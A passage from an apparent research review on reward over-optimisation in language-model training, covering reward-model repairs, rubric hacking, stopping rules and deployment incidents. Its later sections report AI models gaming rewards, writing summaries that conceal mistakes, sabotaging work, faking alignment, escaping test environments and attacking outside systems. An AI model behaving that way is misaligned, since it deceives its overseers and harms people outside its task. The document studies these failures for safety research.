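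Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can agree on wrong scores for replies far from their training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement about a reply and the reply's gold score. It was −0.05 for ordinary replies, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise, but −0.70 for replies written to fool one of the models. Ensembles are therefore most useful against bad replies that only some members overrate. They also require developers to run several reward models on every reply.

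### Training a reward model on its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues used this disagreement to find bad replies that a reward model overrates, then trained the reward model to reject them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker, a language model rewarded for replies that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The researchers keep the replies on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an ordinary reply that the target scored above average, and label the ordinary one as better without having a person check.

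The labels seem to be mostly right. Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each of three leading reward models, and agreed that the model had scored the worse reply higher in 79% to 100% of them. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation.

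The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack on the new version. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained in the usual way, as measured by language models' ratings of the replies.

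In a separate test with a gold model, the best gold reward rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from a smaller decline later in training, so a developer who stops near the peak gains little. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another.

Adv-RM also shares a weakness with ensembles. If both reward models give padded answers high scores, padding produces no disagreement, so the attacker is not trained to produce it.

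Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper repair that needs no retraining. A reward model's final layer multiplies the network's internal representation of a reply by a list of weights, $w$, to produce the score. From pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer, their method, HARVE, estimates the directions in which the representation shifts when a particular flaw is present. It then removes the part of $w$ that responds to those directions:

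$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, eight reward models chose the sound answer 15 to 36 percentage points more often after the edit. On other flaws, five of the models improved and three got slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues tested the edited models only on fixed pairs of answers, and say they did not study what happens when a policy trains against them. HARVE is a promising way to correct a known flaw, but its effect on over-optimisation is unknown. A policy could exploit other flaws instead of the ones HARVE removed.

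### Adding penalties while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues observed this when they retrained a reward model, and proposed correcting the reward during training instead. Their experiments are among the most informative on preference reward models because they used a recent 35-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on tasks that developers care about.

In the first task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, and the researchers measured quality on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling sessions scored from 1 to 6. In the second task, the policy wrote short stories. The reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories, and the benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, scored from 0 to 100.

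When the policy trained on the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the creative writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The repetition also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

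#### How the penalties work

The method, called Dynalize, adds two language models to the training loop. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for faults that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the fault in replies to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new reply for every fault on the list. The training reward at step $t$ is

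$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y),$$

where $B_t$ is the current list of penalties, $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A reply with three listed faults therefore loses 1.5 points. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies triggers it any longer.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. They covered asking several questions at once, explaining why an exercise works when the patient hadn't asked, and breaking up nearly every clause with a dash. The story run produced 15, including one for plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

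The method has to catch a fault before every reply has it, because training compares each reply with the average of 16 replies to the same prompt. If a share $p$ of those replies has the fault, a penalty of $\lambda$ lowers their reward relative to the average by $\lambda(1-p)$ and raises that of the others by $\lambda p$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, when 60% of replies begin with "Okay", those replies lose 0.2 and the others gain 0.3. If all 16 began with "Okay", the penalty would lower every reward and the average equally, so it would have no effect on training.

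#### Results

"End" in the table is an average over the evaluations between steps 150 and 200, and "final" is step 200.

| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, with penalties | Stories, reward model only | Stories, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, peak | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, end | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, final | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
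| Reward model's score, end | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The penalties raised the peak and also slowed the decline, which few other remedies do. Even without them, stopping in time would have achieved a lot, since in both tasks the best checkpoint from training on the reward model alone recovers nearly three quarters of Dynalize's advantage at step 200.

Roughly half of the improvement in counselling at the end of training came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66. The others rose by 0.19 to 0.35, so the method improved the policy's style more than its clinical skill. The policy's most common faults became rarer but never disappeared, and the list of faults kept growing.

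Baldo and colleagues also tried training over longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input included earlier replies, so it could have penalised repetition. The policy still exploited the reward model, often in the same ways.

The size of these gains is uncertain because language models played the patients and graded both benchmarks, and the main grader was the same model that proposed the penalties. Two other models regraded the counselling sessions and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64, compared with the original 0.45. The result therefore doesn't depend on one grader's preferences, but it could still reflect preferences that language models share. The counselling data and reward model are private, so outsiders can't repeat that half of the work. The method can only address faults that have already appeared often enough for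 a language model to detect them.

### Why retraining did not stop the exploits

Dynalize produces a list of faults with many examples of each, which a developer could try to use to fix the reward model permanently. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling by adding about 15,000 new pairs, built from replies written during training, to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty.

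The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on its test set, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When the policy was trained against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the faults that emerged were different from those in the first run.

Wolf and colleagues, in contrast, found that policies over-optimised less with each round of retraining. The most important difference is probably where the new labels came from. Wolf and colleagues' gold model compared fresh replies from the tuned policy, so it could penalise any fault it could detect, including ones nobody had listed. Baldo and colleagues derived their labels from the list of faults and the old reward model's scores, without any new judgement by psychologists.

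Relying on the old scores causes two problems. First, a reply with an unlisted fault that the old reward model scored highly could easily qualify as a preferred reply, so the new data could reinforce that fault. Second, many of the pairs may have taught the reward model little. If the penalised replies were spread evenly over the range of scores, the old reward model would already have ranked about seven pairs in eight correctly. The true figure is probably lower, because the listed faults tended to earn high scores.

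The two results are also closer than they first appear. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and Wolf and colleagues still saw over-optimisation after their first retraining and some after their third. The faults that appeared were mostly new, which suggests that the extra pairs corrected many of the old ones. Accuracy could still stay the same if the test comparisons contained few examples of the listed faults.

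Differences in scale may also matter. Wolf and colleagues' first reward model had at most 160 million parameters and learned from only 1,000 comparisons, so it had a lot of room to improve. The counselling reward model began with 30 times as much data.

To separate these explanations, researchers could have psychologists compare 15,000 pairs of fresh replies from the tuned policy, then train a third reward model on their choices. If the third model resisted exploitation much longer than the second, the source of the labels would be the main cause of the second model's failure. If it failed just as quickly, the findings from small models would look less relevant to a 35-billion-parameter policy. For now, the counselling result is good evidence against patching a reward model from a list of known faults, but weak evidence against relabelling by people.

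### Programs that check answers

Developers can avoid many of these problems when a program can check the result. Baldo and colleagues write that rewards from these checks allow much longer training than preference models do.

The benefit depends on using a fixed rule as the checker. In the mathematics experiments of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), GPT-4o independently graded 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. The reward from a rule-based checker stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout. When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to check answers replaced the rules, the reward and the grades diverged after about 450 training iterations. The questions had definite answers in both cases, but the policy could learn to produce wrong answers that the model accepted.

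Programs that check answers work well for mathematics problems with a single final answer, code with thorough tests, and instructions about format or length. They are of little use for medical advice, where an answer can include all the correct facts and still mislead the patient.

### Written rubrics

For medical and scientific questions, developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria, such as "states that the drug can cause drowsiness", for the reply to one prompt. A language model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Experts can read a rubric and correct it.

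Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The grader can give credit for a criterion the reply doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. A better grader can fix only the first problem.

Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with a weak and a strong grader, and had three leading models from different companies regrade the replies. At each evaluation, they calculated the share of criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit that all three models rejected.

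| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judges on untuned replies, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| New credit that all three judges reject, medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credit that all three judges reject, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

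By step 450, the policy trained with the weak grader had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. Both graders made much the same kinds of mistakes, though the strong grader made about a seventh as many. They credited replies that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the reply never made, or accepted statements that were on topic but missed the specific point.

The second failure remained even with strong grading. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a judge using the rubric preferred the tuned policy's reply on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the *untuned* policy's reply on 78.4%. Tuning raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

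The rubrics' contents probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and very little rewarded leaving things out. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by adding claims, each of which could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Rubrics could include criteria against padding and unsupported claims, but rubric writers would need to anticipate each fault.

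*Rubric Dropout* proposes making a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, the method ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores every reply to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A habit that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening with a neat bulleted summary, adds nothing to the score on many steps, while a reply that is better in many respects still scores well.

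Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward good organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant of the method groups similar criteria and removes them as a block, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%.

The results below are for 8-billion-parameter policies, with half the criteria removed and a stronger model as the gold judge. The later score is an average over steps 400 to 600.

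| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Later gold score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Policies trained with dropout still got worse after their peak. In the science task, the gold score fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 with dropout. That is a useful reduction for one extra line of code, but dropout barely changed the best score. It also can't correct for what the rubric omits, because the policy is still optimised for the same criteria on average.

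Rubrics work well when experts can list most of what a good answer needs and the developer can afford a strong grader. For counselling, fiction and other work that depends on tone and judgement, developers can combine written criteria with a preference reward model. Baldo and colleagues did this by using the reward model to judge overall quality and writing criteria only for faults.

### Deciding when to stop

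Every remedy tested on long training runs left some decline or some exploits, so developers still need to decide when to stop training. They can't use the training reward to decide this. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before, even though the judges' scores in the weakly graded runs had peaked much earlier.

The most direct solution is to save the policy at regular intervals and grade its replies with a grader that wasn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* describes doing this every 20 steps with a judge that cost about 20 times as much per word as the training grader. Such a judge would be too expensive for scoring every training reply but is affordable for occasional checks.

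The outside judge should make different mistakes from the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and again with a general language model that was not trained on them. Evaluation with the general model revealed more reward hacking. But even a separate judge can be fooled. On one set of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks, people said the reward model had preferred the worse reply in 83% of pairs, but a 405-billion-parameter language model agreed in only 24%.

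Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal for rubric training that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten replies to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable the same policy would find those replies without seeing the rubric. For a prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, the average difference per word or word fragment is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } y}\right].$$

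A value of −0.1 means that the geometric average probability per fragment is about 10% lower when the policy can't see the rubric. $\Delta$ should rise towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted, but stall or fall if it learns to fool the grader instead.

Within each of the four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and its peak was within 100 training steps of theirs. It can therefore help avoid the worst of a long decline, but it is too coarse to pick the best checkpoint. $\Delta$ also measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it misses anything the rubric omits.

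Simple counts can reveal patterns that judges miss when they read one reply at a time. A developer can record the average length of replies, the share that use lists, and the most common opening words, then compare these with the same figures for the preferred replies in the training data. A rise in lists, or in replies beginning with "Okay", would be obvious long before people agreed on whether quality had fallen. Such counts don't prove that the policy has got worse, but they show where a person should look. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to test automatic detectors of this kind, by planting known biases in a grader and letting a policy learn to exploit them.

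Evaluations are noisy, so one low score is a poor reason to stop training. It is safer to continue until the outside score has fallen several times in a row, then go back to a checkpoint near the peak. If several checkpoints are about equally good, the earliest is the better choice, because under Gao and colleagues' formula stopping at half the ideal KL gives a higher score than stopping at double.

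The winning checkpoint also needs a new test on fresh prompts, to remove the bias that comes from picking the highest score. If a developer evaluates 30 equally good checkpoints with a random error of one point each, the highest scorer will appear about two points better than it is. People with enough time and expertise to check the replies can also look for faults that the automated judges share with the reward.

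## Whether the findings hold for large deployed models

Most controlled experiments on over-optimisation use policies of a few billion parameters or fewer, with a larger reward model in place of people. Companies deploy much larger models and rarely publish comparable curves. Applying the experiments to deployed models depends on four premises:

1. A large reward model is a fair stand-in for people.
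2. The size of the policy makes little difference.
3. Training against one reward, in separate rounds, resembles the way companies train.
4. Developers can see when true quality starts to fall.

If all four premises were true, a company could run small experiments, fit a curve to them and estimate how far to train a large model. The experiments can still be useful if some premises are false. For example, they might correctly show that quality eventually falls but give the wrong estimate of when.

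### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't detect cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want. In one such case, people trained a robotic hand to grasp a ball by choosing between its attempts, and it learned only to look as if it were grasping the ball.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that its results might not transfer to real training, because different reward models' scores tend to be correlated. Its gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 networks, so they probably shared some errors. Suppose padding a reply raises its proxy reward by 2 points and its gold reward by 1.5, while people would mark it down by 1. The experiment would show the gold reward still rising, only 0.5 points behind the proxy. The real gap between the proxy and people's ratings would be 3 points, and quality would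 have been falling from the start. Shared errors therefore make over-optimisation look milder than it is and make quality seem to peak later than it does.

When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summariser too far against its reward model, human judges also found that the summaries got worse, so the decline isn't an artefact of using a gold model. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves on a second task, answering questions with a web browser.

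The first premise is sound enough to show that quality rises and then falls, but not to show where it peaks. Using human raters would not fully solve the problem, because RLHF can train a policy to mislead them.

### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one of 1.2 billion. They suggest this may be because tuning with a KL penalty can be understood as updating the starting policy on new evidence. A larger policy might then start with a better model of the human demonstrations without optimising any harder against the reward model. They didn't test this.

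Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that policy size could matter a great deal in tasks that didn't involve language. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas, each paired with a true one, for four simulations: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on these tasks. Depending on the task, the largest policy had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

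Under five of the nine formulas, true reward fell as policies grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a particular size. One of these sudden falls came from the exploit described earlier, in which self-driving cars block a motorway's on-ramp to raise average speed. Smaller policies let the cars join the traffic, and only policies beyond a certain size blocked the ramp. Someone who tested only the smaller policies would have had little reason to expect this.

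In the epidemic simulation, the true reward counted the political cost of restrictions, but the proxy left it out. Larger policy models imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in hospital. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it incurred the political cost of imposing strict rules with no visible outbreak.

In most of the tasks, the flawed proxy rewards had a clear positive correlation with the true rewards, even for trained policies, so their flaws were not obvious. Greater capability was not always harmful. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies flew better and also scored more points, which was the true reward, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

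Pan and colleagues' results show that a small policy can be a poor guide to a large one, but their networks were tiny. One policy they treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units. A network that small may be unable to represent the exploit, whereas even a small language model starts with a wide range of skills. The sizes at which their policies changed therefore can't be used to predict the size at which a language model might change.

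In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models, but they too used hand-written rewards. They turned small grid games into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In two of the games, they trained the policy on an observed reward and tracked a hidden reward for the intended behaviour. A gap between the two rewards appeared with training. The untrained models did badly on both and showed no comparable gap, so the gap came from the training.

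In the game Boat Race, the policy is supposed to complete laps of a circuit, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned about 22 points of observed reward and about 0 of hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without training it on the game. It completed laps and earned 24 points of observed reward and 48 of hidden reward. The observed reward was therefore nearly the same for the exploit and the intended behaviour.

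The other game, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The two smaller models learned to take it and earned almost no hidden reward. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 points of observed reward and 10 of hidden reward, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The gap between observed and hidden reward is 15 points at both sizes in these rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao write that it narrowed at 14 billion. They lacked the budget to continue the 14-billion-parameter runs until training settled, so longer training might have changed the result.

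These failures differ from the late decline in Gao and colleagues' curves. The policies found a behaviour that earned reward and stopped exploring before they discovered the intended solution. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it.

| | Gao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Çağatan and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Language models, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Small networks for control tasks and a game | Language models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters |
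| Reward used in training | Learned reward model | Hand-written formula | Hand-written game reward |
| Measure of quality | Larger reward model | A second formula | Hidden game score |
| Effect of a larger policy | Almost the same peak and gap | Lower true reward in 5 of 9 cases, suddenly in 4 | Gap present at every size |

None of the three studies varied the size of a large language model while training it against a learned reward. Baldo and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter policy showed the familiar rise and fall, so policies of that size can still over-optimise. But a result at one size can't show a trend, so the evidence doesn't justify assuming that policy size makes little difference.

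### Several rewards at once

In experiments, researchers usually train a policy against one reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a different process for ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. It tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one update.

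In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public account, says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

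A simple example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. If developers add up several rewards, the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on reward $r_i$. Suppose the main reward puts an honest reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two new changes moves the total by 0.6 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the honest reply is still 0.4 points ahead. With both, the flattering reply is 0.2 points ahead. If the two replies start out equally likely, the ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the honest reply 98% of the time after either change alone, but only 12% of the time after both.

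These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights. OpenAI's account also suggests that several rewards can be safer than one, because the main reward had been restraining flattery. Experiments with a single reward can't show either effect.

#### How a habit passed from one model to the next

Developers can also unintentionally pass the effects of a reward on to later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless but unusually well-documented case. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

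Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which combined a written instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge with a special training reward for the same style. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

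To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

OpenAI describes the resulting feedback loop in five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word.
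3. The policy uses that word more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Developers include some of those replies in the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on this data makes the model still more likely to use the word.

Developers applied the reward only to replies written with the Nerdy instruction, but the habit also appeared in replies written without it. As training went on, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both groups. Some of the spread therefore happened during reinforcement learning, before anyone reused the replies.

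OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. The model's supervised data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and a further search found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habitual too. GPT-5.5 never offered users the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress such mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

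This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the setting where developers rewarded it. It is weaker evidence about how much the reused replies contributed, because OpenAI didn't report training the same model with and without them, and GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the flawed reward before its removal.

Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart each round of iterated RLHF from the SFT model. Restarting works because it discards the bad behaviour the last policy learned, but it can't do so if the SFT model was trained on that policy's replies.

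Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of replies and adds 0.2 points to the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution raises its share to 0.73%. If developers restart from the original SFT model, the next round ends at 0.73% again. If they instead train a new SFT model that exactly reproduces the tuned policy's replies, the next round ends at 5.2% and the one after that at 29%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this growth, because each new reference policy already uses the phrase more often. Mixing in other training data would slow the growth.

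#### Thousands of tasks

Training a model to act as an agent involves many more rewards. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays a Fortune report that companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and monitor them. Each exercise takes place in an environment made up of a task, the tools for doing it and a way of scoring the result.

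Faults in a few training environments can affect a model's behaviour in others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two examples from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, apparently because the prompts in some other environments did.

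In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month while it rebuilt its training system. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. Clean rounds of fine-tuning against a single reward are useful as experiments because they can isolate one cause of failure, but they don't resemble this kind of training.

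### Seeing quality fall

Researchers who use a gold model as the standard of quality can record both its reward and the proxy reward throughout training, but a company has to judge quality from tests and user feedback, which may miss a new fault or even reward it.

Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation gave generally good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' unease.

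The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how people used the model. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people could therefore do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early use had shown a problem, and late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good.

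The goblins took much longer to trace. In November 2025, OpenAI was investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users, and it counted uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had noticed them and asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time. The company found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

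#### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A more general approach is to look for unusual behaviour without specifying its form in advance. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people have checked. The detectors receive no information about the true reward.

Pan and colleagues measured how often each detector would rate a randomly chosen faulty policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. These are the results for two ways of summarising the differences in actions:

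| Flaw in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: only some roads measured | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed in place of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector worked well on some flaws and did little better than chance on at least one. The best detector depended on the flaw, which a developer wouldn't know beforehand. These were simple early detectors tested on few policies, so the results don't rule out better ones.

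#### What monitoring has caught and missed

Developers sometimes catch problems during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed the disclaimers and the notes to a reviewer, discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training and changed the environments before continuing. But the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use.

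Testing before release has missed more serious problems. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the company acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment that severe.

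In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, which Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* summarises. One concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarises its progress so that it can continue tasks too long for it to process at once. Some of these summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, the relevant training run ended on 30 May, and a monitor detected the behaviour on 9 July. It appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes this to misleading answers having earned higher rewards in training.

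A lower rate of detected misbehaviour can mean that a model misbehaves less or that it is better at avoiding detection. In a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the detection of fairly open misbehaviour is partly good news about OpenAI's monitoring. It adds that much less detected misbehaviour in future models could be more concerning, because those models might have learned to hide it.

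The fourth premise therefore holds best for faults that developers already know how to measure. Even then, they have to act on the warning.

### When gaming a reward affects other behaviour

So far, the fault has mostly been the rewarded behaviour itself, such as flattery or a favourite word. More seriously, a policy rewarded for cheating on one kind of task may start to behave badly on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

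The best-known study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. As *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it, a model that learned to cheat in coding environments could also sabotage work and pretend to share its developers' aims in some evaluations. The model had exploited tests of its code rather than a reward model trained on people's preferences, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a chatbot learns to pad its answers or flatter users.

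In a later, related experiment, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments whose rewards it knew to be exploitable, then placed the model in simulated situations. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other computer systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if doing so would satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations.

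The comparison with the original model is good evidence that the training caused the change. But Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their faults, while ordinary training mixes faulty environments with many sound ones. The experiment therefore shows what a high concentration of exploitable rewards can do, but not how much a few of them matter. Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in training is the only cause of its models' misbehaviour.

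*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker effect in GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active, which may have been an early sign of misalignment.

Misalignment also seems to depend on how the task presents the exploit. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in models that never learned to hack. Models trained with prompts that described the exploit as acceptable showed about as little misalignment as those that never hacked. Training on artificial documents that made the same point changed what a model said about reward hacking but didn't prevent the misalignment.

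One possible explanation is that a model learns a general lesson from breaking a rule, but not from the same behaviour when the prompt permits it. If so, adding needless words or mentioning goblins should be less dangerous than cheating on a coding test, because neither clearly breaks an instruction. Learning to deceive raters would be more like cheating. No one has tested this by rewarding the same policy for harmless and deceptive exploits of a preference reward model and comparing its later behaviour on unrelated tasks.

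A reward can also encourage cheating by scoring it no lower than honest failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how that test scored the agents. Financiarul reports that an agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If success scores 1, any failure scores 0 and cheating succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score is $p$ for cheating and 0 for admitting failure, so any chance of success favours cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

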